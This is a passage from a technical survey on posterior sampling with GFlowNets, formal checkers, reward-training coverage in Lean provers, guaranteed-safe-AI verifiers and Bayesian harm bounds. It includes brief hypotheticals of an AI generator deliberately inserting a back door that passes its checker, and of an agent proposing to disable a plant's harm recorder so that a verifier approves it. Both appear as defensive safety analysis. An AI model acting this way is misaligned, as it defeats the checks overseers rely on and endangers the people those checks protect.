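The systems above either search for programs or sample them from an ordinary language model and weight them afterwards. Bengio and colleagues' safety design assumes a model trained to propose relevant hypotheses for each new question. The parts of such a system exist separately. In *GFlowPO*, a GFlowNet-trained language model samples from a posterior over prompts, although such training tends to focus on a narrow region at a time. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) infers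 a posterior over the answer to a question with probabilistic programs and trains a language model on that posterior or its mean, so the model outputs answers rather than programs. The closest case may be the task of generating arithmetic expressions equal to 24, which are tiny programs that can be checked perfectly. Trajectory balance found most of the solutions to this task only after Wang and colleagues had put the complete list in its buffer.

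Causal graphs are easier to sample than programs, partly because every unfinished graph has a score. An unfinished program usually can't run, so it can be scored only once it is complete, and most programs then get a reward of zero. GFlowNet losses need a small positive number instead of zero. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which applies GFlowNet tuning to posteriors over whole responses, gives each response that fails its condition a reward of 10⁻⁸ times its prior probability. If one in a million responses from the original model meets the condition, those responses still hold 99 percent of the target probability. At one in 100 million, their share drops to 50 percent, and at one in 10 billion, to 1 percent. A correct program for a complicated system could easily be that rare. A smaller constant would shift the target back toward correct programs, but it would also widen the gap in log-reward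 that the model has to learn.

Scoring programs also takes a lot of computation. Adding an arrow to a graph changes one term of the reward, but changing a line of a program can alter all its predictions, so every candidate has to run on all the data. Some never finish, so Chan and Cotterell set a time limit. Each method could generate a million candidates in the first molecule experiments. Scoring that many programs at one second each would take about 12 days of processor time, even if running them in parallel shortened the wait. A program with unknown constants takes even more computation, because its marginal likelihood is an average over their possible values.

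Programs that compute the same function cause a different problem. Suppose 1,000 programs compute one function, each with a prior of 10⁻⁶, and a single program with a prior of 10⁻⁴ computes another. If both functions fit the data equally well, the most probable program computes the second function, although the first function is ten times as probable. A correct sampler over program texts would produce the two functions in the right ratio, but it would have to learn all 1,000 versions of the first, and counting distinct programs would greatly overstate how many hypotheses it had found. The factor of 1/k accounts exactly for the different orders in which a graph can be constructed, but no such formula exists for equivalent programs, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.

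Merging programs that behave the same on test inputs is a practical substitute, but the results depend on the number of inputs, which Chan and Cotterell varied from 2 to 256. With few inputs, the procedure merged programs that differed on other inputs and often returned a wrong one. It settled on the true function's group less often when there were many inputs, but was more reliable when it did.

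A first experiment could avoid most of these obstacles by using a programming language so small that researchers can list every short program. They could group the programs by behavior, compute the exact posterior over the groups, and compare it with samples from a GFlowNet-tuned language model. Deleu and colleagues made a similar comparison with 29,281 graphs.

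## Proofs, programs and policies passed to a formal checker

A formal checker accepts or rejects a candidate by exact rules. The proof assistant Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logic. A wrong candidate wastes only the computing time spent on it, so a generator can fail most of the time and still be useful. This makes variety among candidates more valuable than it is under the majority votes of the 2023 experiments, because a checker can pick out a correct answer that appears once in a hundred samples and would lose a vote.

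### One try and many tries

Suppose a model proves a theorem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Allowing many tries per theorem can reverse a ranking based on single tries. Suppose model A always proves 60 percent of the theorems and never proves the rest, while model B can prove 90 percent of them, each with a probability of 0.05 per try. Model A proves more theorems on average with one try at each, but model B overtakes it with enough tries.

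| Tries per theorem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.5% |
| 21 | 60% | 59.3% |
| 22 | 60% | 60.9% |
| 64 | 60% | 86.6% |

An exact checker also makes it easy to combine models, because a valid proof counts whichever model wrote it. If B can prove everything that A can, one try with A followed by 63 with B proves 88.8 percent of the theorems, which is more than B alone proves in 64 tries.

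He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used the formula to work out which proofs training should make more probable. Suppose training raises every success probability by a fifth. If the model proves a theorem half the time, its chance on a single try rises from 50 to 60 percent, but it was already almost certain to succeed within 512 tries. If it proves a theorem once in 512 tries on average, its chance on a single try hardly changes, but its chance within 512 tries rises from 63 to 70 percent. To improve pass@k for a large k, training therefore has to help with theorems that the model proves about once in k tries.

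### Reward training favors common proofs

He et al. used GRPO to train a prover with 7 billion parameters on about 9,600 theorems in Lean, then tested it on 200 others. The trained model clearly beat the starting model with up to 16 tries per theorem, but did worse with the largest numbers of tries, which went up to 512.

To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each training theorem by their probability before training, then checked which ones had become more probable. GRPO usually made the most common correct proofs more probable, but almost never the rarest. They attribute this "rank bias" to the optimizer, since the GRPO objective does not favor common proofs. The drift that Sinha and colleagues described may be a more specific cause, since the model samples common proofs more often and training therefore reinforces them more.

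The main remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable proof in its group. A second remedy makes several updates on each batch. GRPO's clipping stops reinforcing a proof once its probability has risen by a set proportion, so later updates mainly reinforce the rarer proofs. With 32 tries per theorem during one pass through the training set, the starting model proved 7,707 theorems, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and GRPO with both changes 8,065. The last version also had a stronger KL penalty, which by itself prevented the decline at many tries but improved little on the starting model.

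Reward training does not always reduce coverage, however. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that built the prover, had also trained a version with GRPO. With 128 tries per theorem, that version proved 87.5 percent of He and colleagues' held-out theorems, while the starting model proved 83.1 percent. He and colleagues' best recipe reached 88.8 percent in a larger run.

### Matching a filtered target

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, began by writing down the distribution they wanted. It takes the starting model's distribution, removes every proof that Lean rejects and rescales the rest:

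π*(y) = π_ref(y) v(y) / Z

where v(y) is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. This is a posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the checker's verdict as the likelihood. Z is the starting model's success rate on the theorem. The same distribution is the limit of the KL-regularized optimum as β goes to zero.

They approximated this target with a family of divergences that a setting α controls, from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Each sampled proof gets the score (π*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10, and training makes proofs with above-average scores more probable. Two values of α give very different scores:

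| Sampled proof | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 16 times too rare | 7 | 0.003 |
| Correct, at its target frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 16 times too common | −0.875 | −0.003 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

When α is near 1, all correct proofs get nearly the same score, so training works like ordinary reward maximization. Lowering α to 0.25 gives a rare correct proof a much higher score than a common one.

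Kruszewski and colleagues used the same starting model as He and colleagues and also tested on 200 theorems:

| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with He and colleagues' reward | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Filtered target, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
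| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

After GRPO training, the model proved 11 fewer theorems in 256 tries than the starting model did. For one theorem, it wrote the same proof all 16 times. Training with α = 0.25 gained only four theorems, which is weak evidence that it covers more than the starting model. The trade-off is much clearer. The three runs with a filtered target differ only in α, so they show that the divergence affects coverage even when the target is fixed. A narrow target causes collapse, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but training with α near 1 narrowed the model here even though the target was broad.

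A perfect sampler would avoid the trade-off because the filtered target contains only correct proofs. One sample would be enough to prove any theorem that the starting model could ever prove. Variety helps in these experiments because the trained model is still far from the target, and varied attempts are more likely to include a correct proof.

The comparison did not include a GFlowNet. On fresh samples, trajectory balance follows the gradient of reverse KL, so its results would probably be close to GRPO's unless it also replayed rare proofs. The evidence comes only from one 7-billion-parameter model and short proofs in Lean. Small values of α also made training unstable without the cap on scores.

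### A first GFlowNet test in Lean

*Proof Flow* tried trajectory balance on Lean proofs in 2024, with a model of about 350 million parameters. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones. Different series can lead to the same goal, but *Proof Flow* included all earlier tactics in the description of each state, so only one series could lead to each state and the flow did not have to be divided.

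Completed proofs got a reward of 1. A series that ended in a Lean error got at most e^(−15), or about 0.0000003, and an unfinished proof got a reward based on how plausible the original model found its tactics. The model trained on 1,000 theorems with proofs of at most three steps. In the test, a search program used the model's suggested tactics for up to 30 seconds per theorem:

| Training | Theorems proved, out of 20 |
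|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Supervised tuning | 9 |
| GFlowNet with replay buffer | 9 |
| GFlowNet, fresh samples only | 8 |
| GFlowNet, fresh samples, no credit for unfinished proofs | 9 |

These results don't show which method is better. With only 20 theorems, a difference of one is not meaningful, and each figure is the best of about 100 evaluations on the same theorems. Every GFlowNet batch also contained a known correct proof, so some of the improvement over the untrained model may have come from those proofs, as it did with supervised tuning. The version with the replay buffer became unstable about halfway through training. *Proof Flow* lists a comparison with PPO as unfinished work and doesn't measure how many different proofs each model finds.

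### Can reward training go beyond the starting model?

The decline at large k is part of a wider dispute. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. They also found that the starting models' samples already contained the reasoning in the trained models' answers. They concluded that the starting model limits what this kind of training can achieve, whereas distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can add new reasoning.

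Kruszewski and colleagues accept this conclusion and explain that the filtered target can only reweight what the starting model already writes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, at least for training that presents problems in a planned order. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which only penalizing wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while only rewarding correct answers reduced diversity. The first result makes sense because lowering the probability of a wrong answer frees probability for all the others, including rare correct ones.

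Much of the disagreement depends on what "could solve" means. A language model gives some probability to every string, so in principle it can write any proof. Suppose its chance of proving a certain theorem is one in a million per try. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries is then 0.03 percent. If training raises the chance per try to one in a hundred, the chance over 256 tries becomes 92 percent. Someone who thinks the model could already write any proof with a nonzero probability will call this sharpening, but for anyone limited to a few hundred tries, the model has learned to prove a new theorem.

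The samples a model can produce during training also limit what it can learn. When all 32 tries at a theorem fail, GRPO learns nothing from that theorem. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, this happens 97 percent of the time. A generator that keeps producing rare proofs gives later training more successes to learn from, which may be a better reason to preserve coverage than the final pass@256. But both GRPO and a posterior sampler need exploration or outside examples to find what the starting model almost never writes.

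### Guaranteed safe AI

Some safety researchers want to apply the same division of labor to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other critical infrastructure, and that above some level of risk or capability, their developers should have to demonstrate safety. Their framework combines a world model, a safety specification that states what effects the system may have, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

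For a policy, meaning a rule that chooses actions, the proof often takes the form of a certificate: a set of states that the system can never leave. In the chemical plant, suppose the specification is that pressure must stay below 100 bar. In the world model, pressure rises by at most 2 bar a minute, and opening a vent lowers it by 5. A generator proposes the policy "open the vent at 90 bar or more" and the certificate "pressure stays below 92". The checker needs to examine only one step:

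- If the pressure is below 90, the vent is closed and the next reading is below 92.
- If it is between 90 and 92, the vent is open and the next reading is below 89.

So if the pressure starts below 92, it stays below 92 forever, and the policy is safe. Control researchers already build small controllers by having a neural network propose a policy and a certificate. A solver then searches for states where the certificate fails, and each one it finds becomes a new training example. No one appears to have fine-tuned a language model with a GFlowNet loss to propose policies together with certificates.

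The proof holds only in the world model. If a runaway reaction can raise the pressure by 12 bar a minute, a plant at 89 bar can reach 101 bar before the vent opens. The certificate still passes, because the checker has no access to the plant.

An error in a sampled world model is therefore more dangerous than one in a sampled policy or certificate. The checker rejects a bad policy or certificate, so the generator's quality affects only how long the search takes, but a bad world model can pass every formal test. Data can rule out some world models, but several may fit equally well, as the Markov-equivalent causal graphs do. A team could require a policy to be safe under every world model it has sampled, whether causal graphs or programs. This protects against a runaway reaction only if at least one of the samples includes it, so poor coverage can make the result unsafe.

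### ARIA changes course

The largest public test of the framework is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann in the revised version of *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical work. Technical Area 1 was to build the tools, and Technical Area 2 was to fund machine learning research on the abilities the workflow needed.

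ARIA (2025) explained in November why it had stopped choosing teams for the second phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. Based on the progress of the last four or five frontier models, he expected many of the required abilities to "come online soon by default". This was a forecast about general-purpose models, not an experimental comparison with specialized ones. Still, it is informative that ARIA decided not to fund a dedicated generator for a programme designed around checked AI outputs.

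Nora Ammann took over the programme in 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a wider Technical Area 1, with plans to turn the tools into open infrastructure and apply them first in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents. These goals are narrower than a verified world model of a power grid or an economy. Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behavior is much easier to model exactly than a chemical plant's.

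### Large verified results in 2026

General-purpose agents have since done much of what Dalrymple expected. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The team started with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted these into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the program would not crash on any input up to a fixed size.

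The guarantee is limited to 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

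Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a similar effort in mathematics. In 11 days, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of agents worked from a shared plan that closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, and a plain-language description of each theorem helped them find and reuse earlier results. Anthropic reports an output of about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each intermediate theorem.

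### Is posterior sampling still needed?

These results show that finding proofs doesn't require training a model to match a posterior over them. The agents were general-purpose models, and there is no sign that anyone trained them this way. Pass@k also describes their work poorly, because the formula assumes independent tries at a whole proof, while an agent reads the checker's error message, repairs the faulty step and keeps the parts that passed.

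Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and the model proves each with probability 0.2 per try. Writing the whole proof at once would take about ten million tries on average, while checking each lemma separately would take 50. No realistic gain in coverage could reduce the number of tries as much. Variety still matters in choosing the plan, because a plan may include a false lemma, which no number of tries will prove. The Fermat's Last Theorem project took its plan from Wiles's proof, so it provides little evidence about how best to search for a plan.

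Posterior sampling might still let the search use fewer tokens. At 200,000 tokens per theorem, a generator that wastes fewer tries on near-copies of failed proofs could make a large saving. A test would need two versions of the same agent with the same checker and token budget, one of them trained to match a filtered target. The Lean experiments with single tries don't settle this, because repair and decomposition may remove most of the advantage of a varied generator.

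A separate safety argument supports controlling how a generator chooses among candidates that pass. Suppose 1,000 programs satisfy a specification and one of them contains a back door that the specification doesn't forbid. If all 1,000 are equally probable under the prior, a correct posterior sampler picks the dangerous one once in 1,000 draws on average. A generator that is trying to insert the back door picks it every time, and the checker accepts it every time. The argument requires a trustworthy prior and evidence that the sampler matches its target. No such evidence exists for language models writing long programs.

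The specification is now the weaker part of the process. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write for a company that sells verification services, but their point in *The proof is in the spec* is hard to dispute. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to choosing the model, the assumptions and the property to prove. For example, a specification that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order accepts a program that always returns an empty list. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use the term "formally verified" for very different things.

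Sampling could help here in the way Chan and Cotterell used it to identify hidden functions. A model could write many formal versions of a requirement, group those that accept the same programs, and ask a person about a case on which the groups disagree. In the sorting example, one question about the empty list would be enough. A checker can't reject a specification just because it misdescribes what people want, or a world model just because it misdescribes how the plant behaves. A verifier that bounds the probability of harm, instead of proving safety in a single model, would need the plausible alternatives and their weights, which proofs can't supply.

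## A harm bound computed from a posterior over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a verifier that estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows that. The paper therefore derives upper bounds on the true probability from the posterior over theories and each theory's prediction of harm.

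### A committee with one correct member

The paper uses the analogy of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it may approve a disastrous action when the correct member is in the minority. If it instead adopts the most pessimistic estimate, it can never underestimate the harm. But real theories differ in plausibility, and someone can always invent one in which a given action ends in disaster. The verifier therefore has to take each theory's posterior probability into account.

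Suppose the operators of the chemical plant must decide whether to keep it running after the high gauge reading:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm if the plant keeps running | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Stuck valve | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Runaway reaction | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.11, the average probability of harm. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the verifier shuts the plant down. If the sampler no longer produces the runaway-reaction theory, the average is about 0.02 and the plant keeps running.

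A sampler can also miss the reaction by chance. If the verifier averages over 20 draws, one runaway reaction among them is enough to push its estimate above 0.05, and without one the estimate can't exceed 0.05. A perfect sampler gives the reaction a probability of 0.1, so all 20 draws miss it 12 percent of the time, and the verifier then makes the wrong decision. If the sampler gives the reaction a probability of 0.001 instead, the verifier is wrong 98 percent of the time.

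### Independent data

The simplest result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the set of theories is countable, that no two theories make exactly the same predictions, and that the true theory is in the set with a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate.

The posterior concentrates on the true theory faster when the rival theories' predictions differ more from its own. With each observation, the log ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows on average by the KL divergence between their predictions. If a safety valve opens in 40 percent of tests, a rival theory predicts 70 percent, and the two theories start with equal priors, then after 50 tests the true theory is typically about 15,000 times as probable as the rival. If the rival predicts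 41 percent instead, reaching that ratio takes about 46,000 tests.

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the verifier can bound the probability of harm by picking the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. If this is not the true theory, it has a lower posterior than the true theory but at least as large a product, so its harm probability must be at least as high. The true probability of harm is therefore no higher than the chosen theory's prediction.

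The result doesn't give the operators a way to know when they have enough data. Suppose later readings change the posteriors to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The stuck valve now has the largest product, and its predicted harm probability of 0.05 is low enough for the plant to run. But if a runaway reaction is under way, the true probability of harm is 0.9. The requirement that no two theories make identical predictions is also a serious restriction, because it excludes Markov-equivalent causal graphs.

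### Data that depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. Without independence, the true theory may never dominate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues construct an example in which only the first observation distinguishes two theories. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives an alarm on the first day a 10 percent chance, while its rival gives it a 100 percent chance. One time in ten the alarm sounds, and the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.001. The theories make identical predictions afterwards, so it stays there.

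A weaker guarantee still holds for any δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The proof relies on the fact that the inverse of this posterior never rises on average. Suppose the true theory and a rival both start at 1/2, so the inverse is 2. The true theory assigns an alarm probability 1/2, and the rival assigns it probability 1. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's posterior drops to 1/3 and the inverse rises to 3. If it doesn't, the posterior rises to 1 and the inverse drops to 1. These outcomes are equally likely under the true theory, so the inverse stays at 2 on average. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that such a quantity has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value.

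The first bound for dependent data is

true probability of harm ≤ largest (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, but it can be too loose to be useful. If the three theories of the plant started with equal priors of 1/3 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.09 / (0.1 × 1/3) = 2.7, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If the true theory's prior was 0.001, as it was for the runaway reaction in the original gauge example, the bound is 900. Even when the data rule out all but one theory, equal priors make the bound 30 times that theory's harm probability, so the verifier would reject any action with more than a 1 in 600 chance of harm.

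The stronger bound ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, and then takes the highest harm probability among the theories it kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With equal priors of 1/3, an α of 0.03 is small enough for δ = 0.1 and an α of 0.003 for δ = 0.01. The table compares the estimates before and after the later readings:

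| Estimate of harm | Posteriors 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Posteriors 0.66, 0.33, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Prediction of the theory with the largest product | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Weaker bound, δ = 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| Stronger bound, δ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Stronger bound, δ = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After the later readings, operators can keep the plant running if they require 90 percent confidence in the stronger bound but must shut it down if they require 99 percent, and the mathematics doesn't determine which level they should require.

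### The prior of an unknown theory

All these guarantees fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. If the theories give heads a 70 and a 30 percent chance, getting ten more heads than tails, which is typical after 100 tosses, makes the heads-biased theory 4,800 times as probable as the other. Later tosses will repeatedly reverse the ranking, so the posterior never settles. Even when a posterior settles on the closest theory, that theory can be wrong about harm.

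Choosing α for the stronger bound requires a number for the true theory's prior, so knowing only that the prior is non-zero is not quite enough. With finitely many theories, the smallest prior among them is a safe choice, but an infinite set has no smallest prior.

A rule from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) avoids this problem. It uses the same argument but compares each theory's posterior with its own prior, and keeps the theory as long as the prior divided by the posterior is less than 1/δ. For the plant, the three ratios are 0.56, 1.1 and 3.3. All are below 10, so the rule keeps every theory and the harm bound is 0.9. A poor prior makes the set of kept theories larger but doesn't invalidate it, and *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) describes this loss of precision as gradual.

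If people can invent theories freely, this rule can raise the harm bound to nearly 1 for every action. A theory that fits past data well but predicts that the plant will explode tomorrow has a posterior close to its prior, so the rule keeps it however small that prior was. One such theory is enough to raise the bound this far. The α rule always keeps a finite number of theories and eventually drops the far-fetched ones, but this relies on the assumption that the truth is not far-fetched.

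### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms was described by a string of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its string and a hidden string of the same length had a 1, and the game added random noise to every reward. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most likely to cause an explosion. Games lasted at most 25 turns.

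The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 possible hidden strings, updated exactly after each reward, and preferred arms with higher expected rewards. Over 10,000 games for each setting, the team compared four verifiers:

| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm, known by cheating | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones; usually less reward than with cheating |
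| Largest product | Very cautious |
| Stronger bound | Rejected almost everything when α was near 0 and almost nothing when it was near 1 |

Explosions happen under the cheating verifier because risk accumulates over repeated turns. A 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 percent risk per game, so the threshold for a single action has to be far below the overall risk that people will accept.

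The stronger bound didn't clearly beat the plain average. At middling values of α, the two did about equally well, and neither was consistently ahead. The guarantee also doesn't cover those values. The true string has a prior of 1/1,024, so 90 percent confidence requires an α below about 0.0001, and there is no guarantee when α is above 0.001.

A separate test with randomly chosen arms measured how often the stronger bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. This happened much more often overall than the theory guarantees, but when α was large, the bound was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

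The experiment checks the mathematics using an exact posterior and a set of candidate theories that always includes the true one. It uses no trained sampler, so it doesn't test what happens when a theory is missing.

### Looking for the dangerous theory

Two of the bounds depend on the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so computing them requires searching for that theory. In the plant example, a sampler that matches the posterior draws theories with much smaller products 90 percent of the time. A sampler that draws theories in proportion to this product would draw the runaway reaction 0.09/0.111 = 81 percent of the time. If the reaction's posterior were 0.001 and the other two theories kept their two-to-one ratio, the chance of drawing it at least once in 20 draws would be 2 percent with the first sampler and 53 percent with the second. Bengio and colleagues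 suggest sampling at a low temperature to get closer to the maximum. With the original posteriors, a temperature of 0.5 raises the reaction's share of the second sampler's draws from 81 to 97 percent.

Bengio proposed such a sampler in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). It would draw theories conditional on the proposed action causing harm, much as a person imagines what could go wrong before taking a risk. He considers missing theories much more dangerous than spurious ones. A spurious theory makes the verifier too cautious, but the network will eventually sample it, which gives training a chance to remove it. Training gets no such chance to correct a missing theory, because the network never samples it. He suggests exploring with other samplers and training on the theories in the scientific literature, so that the network would miss only theories that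 people have also missed.

Statisticians have studied aimed sampling for decades. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) points out that even a perfect posterior sampler is inefficient when the quantity to be averaged is already known. For a quantity that is never negative, such as a probability of harm, the best sampler draws in proportion to the posterior times the quantity. The estimate divides each draw's product by the probability of drawing it. For the runaway reaction this gives 0.09/0.81 = 0.11, and the other two theories give the same answer, so one draw is enough.

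That calculation requires the partition function Z, which Goliński and colleagues estimate by training a second network on the ordinary posterior. In a simulated decision about cancer treatment, a posterior sampler needed about 10,000 draws to match the accuracy their method reached with two. When they estimated the probability of rare values, the posterior sampler often drew none. These problems had only a few unknown numbers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to theories written as text.

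An approximation can also lead to the wrong decision even when it minimizes a divergence from the posterior. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives the example of a nuclear plant whose temperature has a posterior with a large safe mode and a small dangerous one. The paper approximates this posterior with a single bell curve. The curve that minimizes reverse KL ignores the dangerous mode. The curve that minimizes forward KL covers more of the range but still gives overheating too little probability, so both lead to keeping the reactor on. A curve fitted to the losses from the decision leads to shutting it down, although it describes the temperature poorly. In a version of this problem in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022), one earlier method that took the losses into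 account still left the reactor on. More recent work on aiming inference at a known quantity includes *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration* (Llorente, Martino and Delgado, 2025).

A GFlowNet could learn the aimed target with its usual loss and a reward of prior times likelihood times harm probability. The proposed action would have to be in the input, because each action has its own dangerous theories. The sampler's frequencies are not beliefs, since the runaway reaction makes up 81 percent of the draws but has a posterior probability of only 10 percent. The sampler can also lose modes during training. If it finds a dangerous theory, anyone can compute that theory's score and reject the action. But the search may have been poor if it finds none, so Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no such theory exists.

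The stronger bound is harder to compute because it requires the relative ranking and combined weight of the leading theories. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

### Specifying harm and protecting the record

The bounds take each theory's probability of harm as given. Bengio and colleagues assume a source of data about harm and leave building it to future work, but they don't require a formal definition of harm. They hope a model can learn to turn a description in ordinary language into a distribution over formal interpretations, so that the verifier also considers interpretations under which an action is harmful.

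Data about harm can be wrong, and an agent may be able to corrupt them. Suppose one theory correctly describes when accidents occur, and another describes when the plant's recording system logs one. While the recorder works, both predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its starting value, say 4 to 96 because the log theory is simpler. The agent then proposes to disable the recorder. Under the accident theory, tampering counts as harm and this action has a harm probability of 0.9. Under the log theory, the probability is zero. The posterior average is 0.036, so the action passes a threshold of 0.05. The stronger bound with an α of 0.003 keeps both theories and gives 0.9.

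This protection works only before the first failure. If an accident happens and the recorder logs nothing, the data count against the accident theory, perhaps heavily enough to remove it from the set, in which case the verifier would rely on the log.

The paper also leaves open how to correct for errors in a learned posterior, especially if the agent proposing actions learns to exploit them. Another open problem is that a complete theory of the world is too large to sample or check, so a practical bound would have to use partial explanations. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, agreed in a 2024 forum post about the paper that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. He described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

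Confidence sets can partly compensate for an imperfect posterior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) builds such a set by comparing each theory's likelihood with that of a running series of estimates, each made before the next observation arrives. Poor estimates make the set larger, but by Ville's inequality it still contains the true theory with the stated probability. A verifier based on this method could tolerate a badly trained posterior, although it would still have to find the most dangerous theory in the set.

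### Caution with a mentor

A verifier that rejects every action is safe but useless. Some theories that predict harm from harmless actions remain consistent with any amount of data, which makes the verifier overcautious. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea for an idealized Bayesian agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could lose far more from a novel plan than it could gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from what they do.

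They prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it won't trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Their safety bound is tighter than one that Cohen and Hutter published in 2020, because it doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment. But the agent can't be built, since its prior covers too many environments to compute. The proofs also assume that the prior includes the true environment, and the agent is only as safe as its mentors.

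The mentors' share of the work also shrinks slowly. Under the main theorem's schedule, the chance of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and later handovers last longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1 percent per step, random handovers alone would leave the mentors in control about 70 percent of the time around step one million and about 4 percent around step one trillion.

These results all concern individual actions and the theories behind them. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues instead bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

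## LawZero's Scientist AI: sampled explanations judged by a separate predictor

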